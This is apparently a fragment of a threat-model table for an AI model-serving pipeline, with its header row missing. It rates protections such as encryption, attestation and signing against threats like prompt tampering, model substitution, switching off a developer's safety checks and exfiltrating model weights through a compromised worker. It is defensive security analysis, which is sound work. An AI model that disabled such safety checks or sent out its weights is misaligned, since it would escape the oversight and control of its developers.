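|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading live prompts and answers, including to train an imitation | Prevents it | Prevents it outside the protected machine | No effect | Keeping secrets out of prompts |
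| Reading stored text | Keeps text out of the gateway's logs | Prevents it if stored copies are also encrypted | No effect | Short retention |
| Seeing accounts, lengths and timing | No effect | Little effect | No effect | Padding hides lengths |
| Stealing keys and using models for free | Little effect | Little effect | No effect | Spending limits; quick cancellation |
| Changing the prompt | Prevents it | Prevents it for the encrypted part | Reveals it if the signature covers the request | Review of prompt changes |
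| Changing the answer | Prevents it | Prevents it | Reveals changes to signed parts | Client-side checks |
| Substituting another model | Prevents a change to the requested name | Reveals it if attestation covers the weights | Reveals it if the signer knows the version | Statistical audits; version records |
| Switching off the developer's safety checks | No effect | Prevents it if the checks run inside | No effect | Checks on the worker |
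| Sending weights out through a compromised worker | No effect | No effect, and makes answers harder to inspect | No effect | A separate cap on outgoing data |
| Delaying or dropping requests | No effect | No effect | No effect | A second protected route |
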